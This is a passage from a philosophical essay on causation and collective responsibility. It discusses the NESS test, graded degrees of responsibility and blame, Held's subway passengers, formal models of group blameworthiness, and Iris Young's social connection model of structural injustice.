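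Lawyers needed such a rule because, under the usual test in court, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened "but for" that act, and by that test neither marksman caused the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out a version, and in 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright built on it and on Mackie, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. Under Wright's NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a contribution is a cause if it was needed to make some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome, even if other sufficient sets were also present.

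The test lets us leave some conditions out of the set. To test one dike keeper, we take only the storm and his lapse. Together they were enough to flood the town, but the storm alone was not, so his lapse was a cause. The same is true of the other four keepers' lapses. Each of the eighty votes for the plan was a cause because it belongs to some set of 51 votes, just enough to pass it. Each token player's refusal was a cause under all three descriptions in the table. The twenty votes against the plan were not causes because they are not necessary to any sufficient set.

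Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, finds Wright's test intuitive but objects that it does not define "sufficient". In an example that Wright also discussed, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea seems sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answered that the sufficient set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that drinking the tea guaranteed her death anyway, because she would either be alive for the poison to kill or already be dead. He thinks a proper definition needs a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and has an equation for how each depends on the others. Wright distrusts such formal models, but *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that such equations can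 express his test correctly.

If the sea broke through one dike keeper's stretch and filled the town before the water reached the other four, then by the standard that clears Claire, only that keeper caused the flood. The others were just as negligent and avoided causing it only by luck.

Omissions are harder to handle. The baker did not mend the dike either, and the town flooded only because nobody else did. If her inaction belongs in the set, everyone in the town caused the flood. In a similar case from Halpern, none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats a patient. He solves it by asking which events depart from what is normal, since normally the doctor assigned to a patient treats him and the rest do not. But he allows several measures of normality, including what usually happens and what morality requires, and these can conflict badly. In a country where everybody keeps quiet about a war,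 silence is statistically normal. If it is to count as a contribution there, the standard has to be what others could reasonably expect of a person, which is a moral judgement.

*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) applies the NESS test to people's decisions alone and notes that, where chance plays a part, even all their decisions together may not guarantee the result. The neglect of the dike did not guarantee a flood, so the sufficient set has to include the storm.

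### How much did each person's act count?

The NESS test treats one of 80 winning voters as just as much a cause as one of 51. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead grade causes by degree of responsibility. An act that was a cause scores 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

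If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter's vote decided the result. Each supporter's degree is therefore 1/6. In the council's vote of 80 to 20, 29 supporters would have to switch to bring the plan down to the 51 votes it needs, so each supporter's degree is 1/30. Each dike keeper's degree is 1/5, because the other four would also have had to do their work. Each silent tenant's degree is 1. In cases like these, the denominator is the number of people in the smallest group that includes the person in question and could have prevented the outcome by acting differently together.

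These degrees need not add up to 1. They total five for the five silent tenants, 51 for the winning side in a 51–49 vote, and two and two-thirds for the eighty councillors. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, though the second could fairly object that 99 others voted the same way. Their rule also ignores the size of contributions. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. The paper gives each a degree of 1/2, apparently by mistake, since the porch would have held if either load had been missing and both should score 1. The paper suggests weighting people by the size of their contributions, but that does not separate these two. It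 would if either load alone could have broken the porch, in which case they would score nine-tenths and one-tenth.

Halpern later called the rule "admittedly a naive definition" and considered others in which responsibility falls faster as N grows. He cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly according to the original rule, and later ones in which they also took into account how many different changes would have made a person's act decisive.

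Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by considering what a person believed. Her degree of blame is the degree of responsibility she should expect to have, given her beliefs when she acts. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which of them has the only loaded rifle, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame of 1/10. This definition gives an odd result for the dike in a winter when everyone knows that a storm is coming. A keeper who neglects his stretch in the belief that the other four are sound has blame of 1, since he expects his gap alone to decide whether the dike fails. One who does so knowing that the others have already given up has blame of only 1/5. Some people will find the second keeper's excuse reasonable, while others will think that such excuses lead to neglected dikes.

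### The harmless torturers

In all these cases, some definite number of acts is enough for the outcome. Derek Parfit, in the same book where he analysed self-defeating aims, described a case with no such number. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on every one of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

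Each torturer can say that he hurt nobody, but Parfit thinks it obvious that they all act wrongly. He offers two explanations. The first is that a harm can be imperceptible, so each torturer does a tiny harm to each of a thousand people. The second is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He prefers the second, partly because it also covers two assassins who shoot a man at the same instant.

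The NESS test has difficulty here. If pain became severe at exactly the seven-hundredth turn, any 700 presses would be a sufficient set, and each press in the set would be necessary to it. But if no single turn is perceptible, it is hard to believe that any one turn makes bearable pain severe. Removing one press from a sufficient set always seems to leave another sufficient set, so no press is necessary to any of them. We can avoid this problem by treating the harm as an amount. Each press adds to the current, as each refusal in the token game takes six tokens from every player, and we need not decide where "severe" begins. We are again describing the outcome exactly, which is what made the boy with the pebble necessary. But the amount of current matters to the victims for its own sake, while the townspeople have no reason to care about a hair's breadth of floodwater.

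### Full responsibility or a share of it

On one view, responsibility is divided among a group's members, so each person's share shrinks as the group grows. On the opposing view, everyone who knowingly joins in is responsible for the whole outcome.

An essay published by Indiana University defends the second view using Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which a village of about 300 people draws lots and stones the loser to death. The essay starts from two people who kill someone together. Each intends the death and counts on the other's part, much as a lone killer counts on the mechanism of his gun, so we have the same grounds for holding each of them fully responsible as if he had acted alone. Adding more people doesn't change this. If responsibility were instead divided equally, each villager would answer for only a three-hundredth of a death, and none would be a murderer. By the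 same reasoning, a man could have a rival killed by getting a million people each to drop a grain of sand into the pit where the rival lay, and almost no blame would fall on any of them. A villager also can't excuse himself on the grounds that the others would have killed the victim without him, because every villager would then have the same excuse.

Someone who believes in shares can answer that no responsibility has vanished, because 300 shares of a three-hundredth make one whole death. She can also appeal to the distinction between fault and guilt that Feinberg drew with his drunk drivers. A man who recruits a million helpers to bury his rival is as wicked as any murderer, even if his share of the death is only a millionth. She can also account for the torturers. Each has a thousandth share in the agony of a thousand people, which adds up to the agony of one victim, as in the Bad Old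 Days. Her view looks weak only when the participants far outnumber the victims, since it is hard to see why a killer should answer for less of a death because somebody else joined in.

Parfit had another argument against shares. A woman can help three other people raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, or she can go elsewhere and save ten people by herself. If she goes, a fifth person will take her place at the lift. Counting by shares, she saves twenty-five people by staying, which is more than ten. But if she stays, the ten die, and the miners would have been saved without her. This is a strong objection to using shares to decide what to do, but less clearly an objection to using them afterwards to assign responsibility.

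The full view also has awkward cases. In Jackson's story, children gather stones for the adults to throw, and it is hard to believe that a child with a pile of pebbles is as responsible as the grown men. Yet the essay says that all who throw are "equally and fully" responsible. The best reply is to drop "equally". A fully responsible person answers for the whole death, not a fraction of it, but how severely others should blame him can still depend on his age, what he knew and how much pressure he was under.

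The law can likewise hold each person liable for the whole of a shared loss. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit Ned's 100-dollar bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Their own rule gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, however, each child is liable for the full 100 dollars, so Ned can recover it all from Suzy if Billy has no money, though he gets paid only once. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also separates who finally pays from who was a cause.

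The essay extends full responsibility to climate change, and concedes that the result is daunting. This does not follow from its argument, which depended on people who intend a death and rely on each other to bring it about. The villagers do this, and councillors who vote together for a plan likewise intend the plan and rely on each other to pass it. Motorists do not intend to warm the planet, and they do not rely on each other's emissions to do so. The silent tenants are even less like the villagers, since each hoped somebody else would prevent the outcome. Most collective failures resemble these last two cases. In them it seems fairer to hold each person responsible for not doing his or her own part, and to vary the blame with how burdensome that part would have been and how much difference it could have made.

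### The condition restated

The third condition could then be that all or most members of the group contributed to the outcome, either by doing something or by failing to do something that others could reasonably expect of them. An act or omission contributes if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome or, where the harm can be greater or smaller, if it added to the harm.

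Because the condition requires a contribution from "all or most" members, a council's mistake is still a collective failure if one member dissents, or twenty. The condition no longer requires that no contribution be sufficient on its own, because that excluded the dike keepers, and the word "most" already excludes the lone arsonist. The peasants who starved under Mao no longer count as having failed, even if the state could not have taken the harvest without their labour, because nobody could reasonably have expected them to risk their lives by resisting. The condition leaves open whether a group's members could have acted differently together.

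If the sea comes in at only one keeper's stretch, the restated condition still implies, uncomfortably, that the flood was not a collective failure, because only one of the five lapses caused it. But the town was also in danger all winter, before any storm came, and all five keepers contributed to that danger because each neglected stretch increased it.

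## Whether a group without leaders could have done otherwise

Any tenant in the dark block of flats could have got the lights back on by ringing the electricity company, but nobody can hold a general strike to stop a war alone. That is why, as *Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt* pointed out, it is hard to ask of a group whether its members could have done otherwise. The New Polis author grants that some people can persuade others to act, but thinks that in many cases nobody can. Several philosophers argue that a group can have an alternative even when none of its members has one.

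### Held's passengers

Virginia Held gave the best-known argument for this view in 1970. She asked whether a "random collection of individuals" could be morally responsible. The people in such a collection have something in common, such as sitting in the same subway car, but no method of making decisions together. In her main example, the passengers watch one man attack another. Several of them could stop him if they acted at the same time, but nobody moves. Her argument, which Schmid examines in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (2016), has roughly five steps.

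1. To be responsible for failing to do something, one must have been able to do it and have understood the nature of what one was doing.
2. The passengers could have stopped the attack together, even if none of them could have done so alone.
3. They understood the situation. The remedy was obvious to any reasonable person, and its likely result was clearly good.
4. So the collection of passengers is responsible for failing to act as a group.
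5. If the collection is responsible, so is every member, though perhaps in very different proportions.

Held illustrates the first step with two examples. A man who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he thought the house was empty, but a man who rings a doorbell that somebody has secretly wired to a bomb is not. In the third step, she thinks we can say that a crowd is aware of something even if we can't say it of each person in it.

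Sometimes the remedy is not obvious. In another of Held's examples, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg, but do nothing because they can't agree on what to do first. Held concludes they are responsible for failing to turn themselves into a group that could decide. She applies the same idea to politics. Someone who thinks the country's political system plainly has to change, but does not know how, may consider himself responsible for his fellow citizens' failure to become a group that could work it out.

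Stanley Bates replied in 1971 that Held's strangers are not really a random collection, because they face the same problem and can talk to each other. This seems right, and it makes her conclusion more plausible for a subway car than for a country. Doan, in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, objects that such examples are too simple. The onlookers had no part in causing the trouble, a single joint action would end it, and the risk is small. None of this is true of climate change, and a rule that people are responsible only when the remedy is obvious would excuse them from responsibility for the hardest problems. Held's point about the pedestrians partly answers him, since people who cannot see a remedy may still be responsible for not organizing to look for one. But organizing is much easier for three pedestrians than for the citizens of a police state, who may not be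 able to do it at all.

### Whether each person should have taken the lead

An individualist will say that the injured man needed one person with the sense to tie up his leg, not a group with a decision procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this side against Held. On this view, each pedestrian had a duty to take charge, and once we have blamed all three for not doing so, no blame is left for the group.

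Schmid finds a related weakness in Held's fifth step. He supposes that the attacker in the subway is much stronger than any one passenger and asks what each passenger is responsible for not doing. Nobody could have overpowered the attacker alone, and nobody had a duty to try, since that would have been too dangerous. Each passenger did have a duty to try to bring the others together. But as a group the passengers failed to stop the beating, and the fifth step does not explain how anyone came to be responsible for that.

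The individualist can reply that there was never anything more to explain. An example in Björnsson (2019), *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, makes this harder to believe. Fifteen children are playing on air mattresses when the wind starts to blow them out to sea. Three adults are on the beach, each with one child among the fifteen. Each adult can swim out and save one child, or any two of them can launch a lifeboat and save all fifteen. But all three are secretly racist, and each would refuse to help the other twelve children if asked. Each swims out for her own child, and the other twelve are lost.

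None of the three adults could have saved all the children, because the other two would have refused to row. In one variant, each can see at once that the others will refuse, and her own child would die if she tried to persuade them, so she has no duty to try. The individualist can blame each of them for her racism, but has to say that nobody is to blame for the twelve deaths. Björnsson thinks, plausibly, that the three are to blame together, since together they could easily have saved everyone.

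Björnsson proposes that a group ought to do something if it is morally important and the members would do it reliably, and not by luck, if they all cared as much as morality can demand of them. If the lifeboat had looked leaky, even good parents might have swum for their own children, and the group would have done nothing wrong. Other philosophers base a group's duty on each member's duty to organise, to reason about what "we" should do, or to be ready to join in. Björnsson objects that the passengers on a small ferry ought not to capsize it by all moving to one side at once, although none of them has a duty to organise against this or even think about it.

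On one account, a group with no leader and no vote could have done otherwise if it would have done so had its members cared as they should. This test is hard for a large group to meet. Under a censored press, the people of a nation might all care enough about ending a war and still not end it, because none of them could find out that the others cared too.

### Feinberg's four arrangements

If the failure belongs to the group, we still have to ask what it means for the members. In a 1968 paper, Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways a group can be held responsible.

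| Whose fault it is | Example |
|---|---|
| One member or a few, though the whole group pays | A clan answers for a killing by one of its men |
| Every member has the same fault, but it need not have led to harm in each case | Many people drive home drunk and one has an accident |
| Every member's fault contributed to the harm | A mob loots a street |
| The group's, but no single member's | A carriage full of passengers gives in to one armed robber |

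The clan's members need not be guilty of anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, families and clans in parts of Africa and central Asia accept collective liability where life is so hard that people survive only by sticking together. Feinberg thought collective liability depends on such solidarity, and he denied that guilt passes from one person to another. In the mob, every member is at fault, but the ringleaders are more at fault than those who hung back.

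The train robbery is the case closest to Held's subway. If all the passengers had rushed the robber, he might have shot one or two, but the rest would have overpowered him. Only a hero would have gone first, so no passenger was at fault for staying in his seat, yet the group had the power to resist. Feinberg suggested that we might call the group at fault but none of its members. On Björnsson's account there was no failure, because people who cared as much as morality demands would also have stayed seated. Björnsson's verdict seems better, since the passengers could have resisted only because there were many of them, and it is hard to see what calling that a fault adds.

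### When not acting is something a group does

Everyone leaves countless things undone, and most are not failures. Schwenkenbecher points out in *Collective inaction* that she and her reader have not founded a community choir in Vladivostok, but that it would make little sense to say they had failed to. Larry May argued in *Collective inaction and shared responsibility* (1990) that inaction is collective only if the group as such has in some sense failed to act. He later distinguished collective omission, in which a group chooses not to act, from collective inaction, in which a loose collection of people does not act as a group although it could have. When people on a riverbank watch a child drown, their failure is usually collective inaction, because they have not decided anything together.

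May thinks that people without leaders are a putative group if they could have communicated and organised had they chosen to, and that they share responsibility as individuals for not doing so. The group itself need not be guilty. For Schwenkenbecher, a group's inaction is a collective failure only if the group could have acted at the time and each member had sufficient reason to contribute, or others reasonably expected it of them. She thinks that even one person's refusal can make the group's inaction a failure. She often finds that the idea can't be meaningfully applied to large and scattered groups, though she thinks that humanity's failure to cut its emissions enough does count.

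A more basic objection is that a loose set of people cannot omit to act. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines someone trapped under a girder that two people could lift. Any two people in the world who did not lift it are equally involved in the victim's death, but only in the sense that he would have lived if they had. It would be absurd to blame two strangers picked at random, so something must connect a pair of people to the girder for their not lifting it to count as something they did. Petersson argues that they are connected if they consider what they could do together as a unit and these thoughts explain how they behave. He tests this idea on three versions of the story, in which you and I are the only people who know of the accident.

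If we have no way of communicating, nobody is to blame. If one or both of us refuse to think about what we could do together, whoever refuses is individually responsible for the consequences. If we both see that a sudden pull would work but argue over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies, we may be responsible as a group.

Petersson concludes that a dictator's subjects as a whole are almost never collectively responsible for failing to revolt, because they have hardly ever considered the matter as a group. Some may be shepherds who know nothing of politics, others may be unable to reach each other, and only a few could have started a revolt. Those few may be individually responsible for not starting one, and some small groups may be collectively responsible.

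His view awkwardly implies that nobody is responsible for the twelve deaths. The three adults on the beach were not responsible as a group, because none of them thought about what they could do together. Each was responsible for the consequences of not seeking cooperation, but there were none, because the others would have refused. The group therefore escapes blame because its members were too callous to consider acting together. Schmid's condition is easier to meet. He thinks a failure is ours if we are aware together of what we ought to be doing, as passengers are when they all see the attack and see that the others have seen it. They need not have discussed it.

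Petersson also disagrees with the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who compares collective responsibility to strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people pay for harm they caused without fault. By this comparison, a whole nation may be open to sanctions although many of its members did nothing wrong. Petersson accepts that such sanctions can be justified, but denies that they involve moral responsibility, which for him implies deserved blame. He notes that Held mentioned the idea that a responsible person deserves blame but chose not to use it, and he complains that responsibility without blame is toothless. This complaint is much stronger against someone who wants to condemn the passengers than against someone who wants them to behave differently next time.

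### Why companies and states are easier

A company or a state has a procedure for making decisions and people whose job is to carry them out, so we can ask whether the procedure could have led to a different decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group is responsible for failing to prevent a harm only if it could have prevented it and others were entitled to expect it to. The second condition is easier to show for an organised group, which may have made promises or exist to prevent such harms. If a fire brigade arrives too late, we blame the brigade for the fire and its chief for how she ran the brigade, rather than blaming her as we would a bystander who had a bucket and did nothing.

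Even the easier case has difficulties. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is blameworthy only if it controls what it does. They do not explain what control is, but argue that it is no more puzzling in a group than in a person. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver later suggest that an organisation has control if it acts on reasons and would respond to different ones. The courier's firm would pass this test if its managers would have changed the timetable in response to a rise in accidents. We can then hold the firm responsible for the timetable, whatever we decide about each manager.

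### A hundred fishermen

Several computer scientists have tried to state exactly what a group could have done. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a hundred fishermen who live by a lake where all the fish will die if ten or more of the fishermen overfish. Each is nearly certain that at least ten others will overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die.

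Friedenberg and Halpern start from an earlier measure of one person's blame. The measure is how much less likely she thought she could have made the outcome, reduced according to how much more she would have had to give up to act differently. Each fisherman thought his own restraint would make almost no difference, so by this measure he is almost blameless. His belief was also reasonable, since it turned out to be true.

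To judge a group, they compare what happened with what its members could have brought about by coordinating, for instance by persuading politicians to limit catches. The cost now includes that of coordinating. Suppose the fishermen could have cut the chance of disaster from 99 to 19 per cent, at a cost that reduces their blame by a tenth. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordinating would have been almost impossible and the group's blame would be close to zero.

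They divide the group's blame with the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. The rule considers every order in which the members could join the group one at a time. A member's share is the amount by which the group's blame rises when he joins, averaged over all those orders. The shares always add up to the blame of the whole group, so if the hundred fishermen are alike, each gets 0.0072. On this calculation, the group is clearly blameworthy, but each man is almost as blameless as before.

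A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote against it for reasons of their own. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that all seven could have raised this to 95 per cent by pressing one another. Given her beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.39 and her own is 0.073. If changing her own vote had been a quarter as burdensome, her blame would be 0.12. A member who held the same beliefs but voted for the bill would still have a blame of 0.022, because she too could have pressed the others.

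If the members' shares of blame must add up to the group's blame, then the group is never to blame unless some of its members are. David Cooper would reject this requirement. He compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which we cannot divide among the ingredients.

### Three factories and three lakes

Another approach is to ask whether anybody had a strategy, meaning a plan that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) say that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had such a strategy at some point. If nobody did, there is a "responsibility gap". Their first example is the launch of American Minuteman missiles, which requires an order from the President and then two officers turning keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are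 responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and the missiles don't launch, nobody is responsible, not even an officer who refused to turn his key, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch.

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) describe three factories that must each dump waste in one of the two lakes available to them. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. Waste from one factory does no harm, but waste from two kills the fish in a lake. If all three dump at once, no factory can guarantee on its own that all the fish survive. Whichever lake factory 1 chooses, for example, the other two may both choose C.

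Now let them dump in order, each knowing what the earlier ones have done.

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Fish | Who could have prevented it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | all live | – |
| A | B | A | die in A | factory 3 |
| A | C | A | die in A | nobody |
| A | C | C | die in C | nobody |
| B | C | A | all live | – |
| B | C | C | die in C | factory 3 |
| B | B | A | die in B | nobody |
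| B | B | C | die in B | nobody |

Four of the six bad outcomes fall in the gap. In each of them, factory 2 chose a lake that made the deaths certain. It is not counted as responsible because it could not have *guaranteed* that the fish would live, since factory 3 might have killed them anyway. Most people would blame factory 2, and it is responsible under another notion that Mohsen and Naumov discuss, which applies to whoever removes the last chance of a good outcome.

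We can also close the gap by changing who decides. If one company owns factories 2 and 3, it can wait to see which lake factory 1 uses and send one factory's waste to each of the other two. It is then responsible whenever fish die. A company that owns factories 1 and 2 can't guarantee that the fish survive, because factory 3 moves last and can spoil any plan. Owning factories 1 and 3 doesn't help either, because factory 2 may make the deaths certain before factory 3 dumps.

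Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has already happened, the gap is closed completely only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person could have settled the matter either way. They call this an elected dictatorship. For example, a dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides, while its three members, who vote by secret ballot, are not.

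This seems to be a problem with the test more than with committees. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and who all vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, but each could have voted to spare it, which was the most that one voter could do. All three are responsible under a "best-effort" standard, and also under the graded measure in the previous section, which gives each a degree of one half. People who could have done their part have a weak excuse if they say only that it would not have been enough.

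### Failure without fault

In Schmid's subway example, one passenger does everything she can to stop an attack. She calls the police and asks the others to help, but they look away. The group that failed seems to include her, since the passengers should have acted *with* her. Schmid says that the failure is still "ours", hers included, but that she is not to blame for it. If this is right, a member of a group responsible for a disaster can be guilty of nothing. Petersson rules this out, because he holds that a group is morally responsible only if we can justly blame its members. Björnsson requires only that at least one member cared too little.

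In Sara Rachel Chant's example, three people hold each other at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up a last sip of water, but anyone who lowers a gun may be shot. Chant argues that the three together are responsible for the death, but none of them is individually. Schmid doubts that she has explained what makes the failure theirs, and suggests it is theirs because they chose to threaten one another. But if they chose that, each of them did something wrong before the question of saving the child arose, and the example is no longer one of a responsible group with blameless members.

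The factories are a clearer case. Suppose they dump at the same moment and cannot communicate. Neither lake is a safer choice for any of them, so every manager makes a best effort and carelessness does not explain the result. If each manager tosses a coin to choose a lake, fish die three times out of four. Petersson would blame nobody, as with the two people who cannot communicate about the girder. Björnsson would have to agree, since the managers would not have known where to dump however much they cared. A rule agreed beforehand, sending factory 1 to lake A, factory 2 to B and factory 3 to C, would have saved the fish every time.

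After the first year, the managers know this. If they can now meet, they have a responsibility to agree on the rule, although none of them did anything wrong. If they can meet but don't, and the fish die again the next year, they will find it much harder to say that they could not have done otherwise.

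## Responsibility to change things, without blame

After the fish die in the first year, the three factory managers have something to put right, although none of them did anything wrong. The New Polis author takes much the same view of whole societies in *Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt*, where calling a group responsible is a way of getting its members to change their behavior, whether or not each of them could have done otherwise. The author states or implies the first five steps of the argument, which also needs a sixth.

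1. Some failures come from a group's norms and practices, and will probably happen again unless these change.
2. A new norm works only if most members adopt it, so no member can bring about the change alone.
3. Members who believe that their group is responsible for a failure are more willing to adopt a new norm.
4. Calling the group responsible can spread this belief.
5. So calling the group responsible can make the failure less likely to happen again.
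6. If calling a group responsible has this effect, we are justified in doing it.

The author claims only that influence is one of the things we want when we call a group responsible, and mentions diplomacy and policy as other ways to get it. We would need experiments to find out whether the belief makes people more willing to change, but we can use arithmetic to check the claim that a norm needs most people.

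### How a norm takes hold

In the public goods game, a player who puts in her 10 tokens gets 6 of them back whatever the others do, so contributing always costs her 4. Suppose contributors disapprove of anyone who keeps her tokens, and one contributor's disapproval is as unpleasant as losing 1.5 tokens. A player who keeps her tokens while the other four contribute saves 4 but suffers disapproval as unpleasant as losing 6. If only two others contribute, the disapproval is equivalent to losing 3, so she still comes out ahead. She will therefore contribute if she expects at least three of the other four to do so, and not otherwise.

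The group can therefore settle into a state where everyone contributes or one where nobody does. If nobody does, the group can stay that way for years, even though every member would prefer that everyone contributed. One or two members who start contributing cannot change this, because they would soon give up.

Now somebody says publicly that the group is responsible for the empty pot. If each player thinks this has persuaded at least three others, they will all put their tokens in. The announcement works partly by changing what each player believes about the others, so talking to each player privately would probably achieve less. Nobody in the example has to blame anyone for the years when the pot was empty, but the new norm lasts only because people will blame those who break it.

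### Praise and blame as influence

The idea that we hold people responsible in order to influence them is much older than the blog. In 1930 the German philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible for an act amounts to asking whom we would have to punish or reward to affect such acts in future. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961 with the example of a schoolboy who has not done his homework. If the boy is lazy, a scolding may make him work. If he is unable to do it, scolding him is silly. We can draw this distinction without deciding whether the lazy boy had free will in some deeper sense. Smart doubted that anyone could have such free will, and Smiley recalls in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that he asked how a choice that nothing determines could be anything but random.

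The view suits groups, since a firm that changes its timetable when people complain is like the lazy boy. Smiley's account differs from Smart's, but she also thinks philosophers have looked for the wrong thing in groups. She argues that "blameworthiness" has no meaning apart from some practice of blaming, whereas the usual view treats it as a fact about an agent's will that holds whether or not such a practice exists. She therefore thinks we should ask whether groups can produce bad things and be blamed for them, rather than whether they have intentions as people do.

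P. F. Strawson made the classic objection to the influence theory in 1962. He thought the usefulness of blame was the wrong sort of reason for it, because a person who resents an injury is responding to what somebody did to him, not trying to manage anybody's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a group *is* responsible, which may depend only on what it did, from whether to *hold* it responsible by saying so publicly, which can also depend on the consequences. Christian List and Philip Pettit point out that holding a group responsible gives its members an incentive to reform it. But it may also start a feud. The New Polis author does not separate the two questions, which is why the sixth step looks too quick.

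The schoolmaster's scolding in Smart's example works because it is unpleasant, whereas the New Polis blog's author hopes to bring about improvement without the unpleasantness.

### Young and the clothes shop

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young had already worked out a much fuller account of responsibility without blame. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) starts with activists who stood outside clothes shops and told customers about the factories that supplied the shops. Most of the workers were female, and some were as young as 13. In busy seasons they typically worked 10 to 16 hours a day. A customer could reasonably reply that the factory's owner was to blame. But the owner might say that he would go bankrupt if he paid more, because exporters pressed him to keep prices low, and the exporters were under the same pressure from the big brands. The American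 retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

Young holds that a manager in this chain who hires thugs to beat workers is guilty of a crime and should be punished for it. But punishing him does not change the other factories, and if his closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She calls the wider wrong "structural injustice". It occurs when many people and institutions, mostly pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules, together expose large numbers of people to domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. She argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process has a responsibility to work with others to change it. She calls this the social connection model and contrasts it with the familiar "liability model", which covers both blame and the duty to pay.

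| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular agents who caused the harm, which by implication clears everyone else | Everyone who helps to keep the process going, even if some of them are also guilty of crimes |
| What is wrong | A departure from normal conditions, which we assume to be acceptable | The normal conditions themselves, such as high unemployment where the factories are |
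| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to an event that is over | Mainly forward, to a process that will go on doing harm |
| Whose responsibility it is | Each agent's, for his or her own act | Shared by people who cannot tell which part of the harm is theirs |
| How people discharge it | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | Only by acting together to change the process |

On this account, the workers are responsible too, because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about the factories. Under the liability model, calling them responsible would mean blaming the victims. Young also gives a practical reason for leaving out blame, similar to the blog's. People who think they are being blamed look for excuses or for someone else to blame, and they can always find both in a long supply chain.

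Young's model covers cases that the blog's notion of collective failure leaves out. Slave owners and shoppers may both gain from a process that harms others, and both count as responsible for changing it. The New Polis blog justifies calling a group responsible by the good that doing so brings, while Young holds people responsible because they contribute to the harmful process, and sees that good as what they are responsible for achieving.

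Some critics reject Young's sharp line between the liability model and the social connection model. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2013), deny that holding one agent liable lets others off. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, both are liable. Barry and Ferracioli think Young was wrong to rely on the "but for" test of causation. Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a great many shoppers and companies could be liable, perhaps not for blame but for at least some of the cost of reform. They add that campaigners did well by blaming Nike, a famous company whose shoes ordinary people wore. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that Young's approach plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so chose to continue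 the Iraq war. It also argues that she found a new ground for holding people responsible and mistook it for a new type of responsibility.

These points show that people can be blameworthy for contributing to a structural injustice, but not that everyone who contributes is. A shopper who buys the only coat she can afford helps keep the factories going, and Young can say what is now expected of her without finding fault with the purchase.

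### How much each person should do

In 2005 Young left open how much each participant owed. In her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she named four things to consider. Risse's (2011) review of the book lists them as how much power a person has over the problem, how privileged she is, how strong her interest in change is, and how well she can join with others to bring it about. Within these limits people have to decide for themselves how much they can do, though others may criticise them for doing too little or for doing something useless.

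Beck (2020) argues in *Two forms of responsibility* that the four considerations are too vague and can conflict. Countries that export oil and gas, for example, have great power over the climate and are privileged by their fuel wealth, but they have a financial interest in keeping things as they are.

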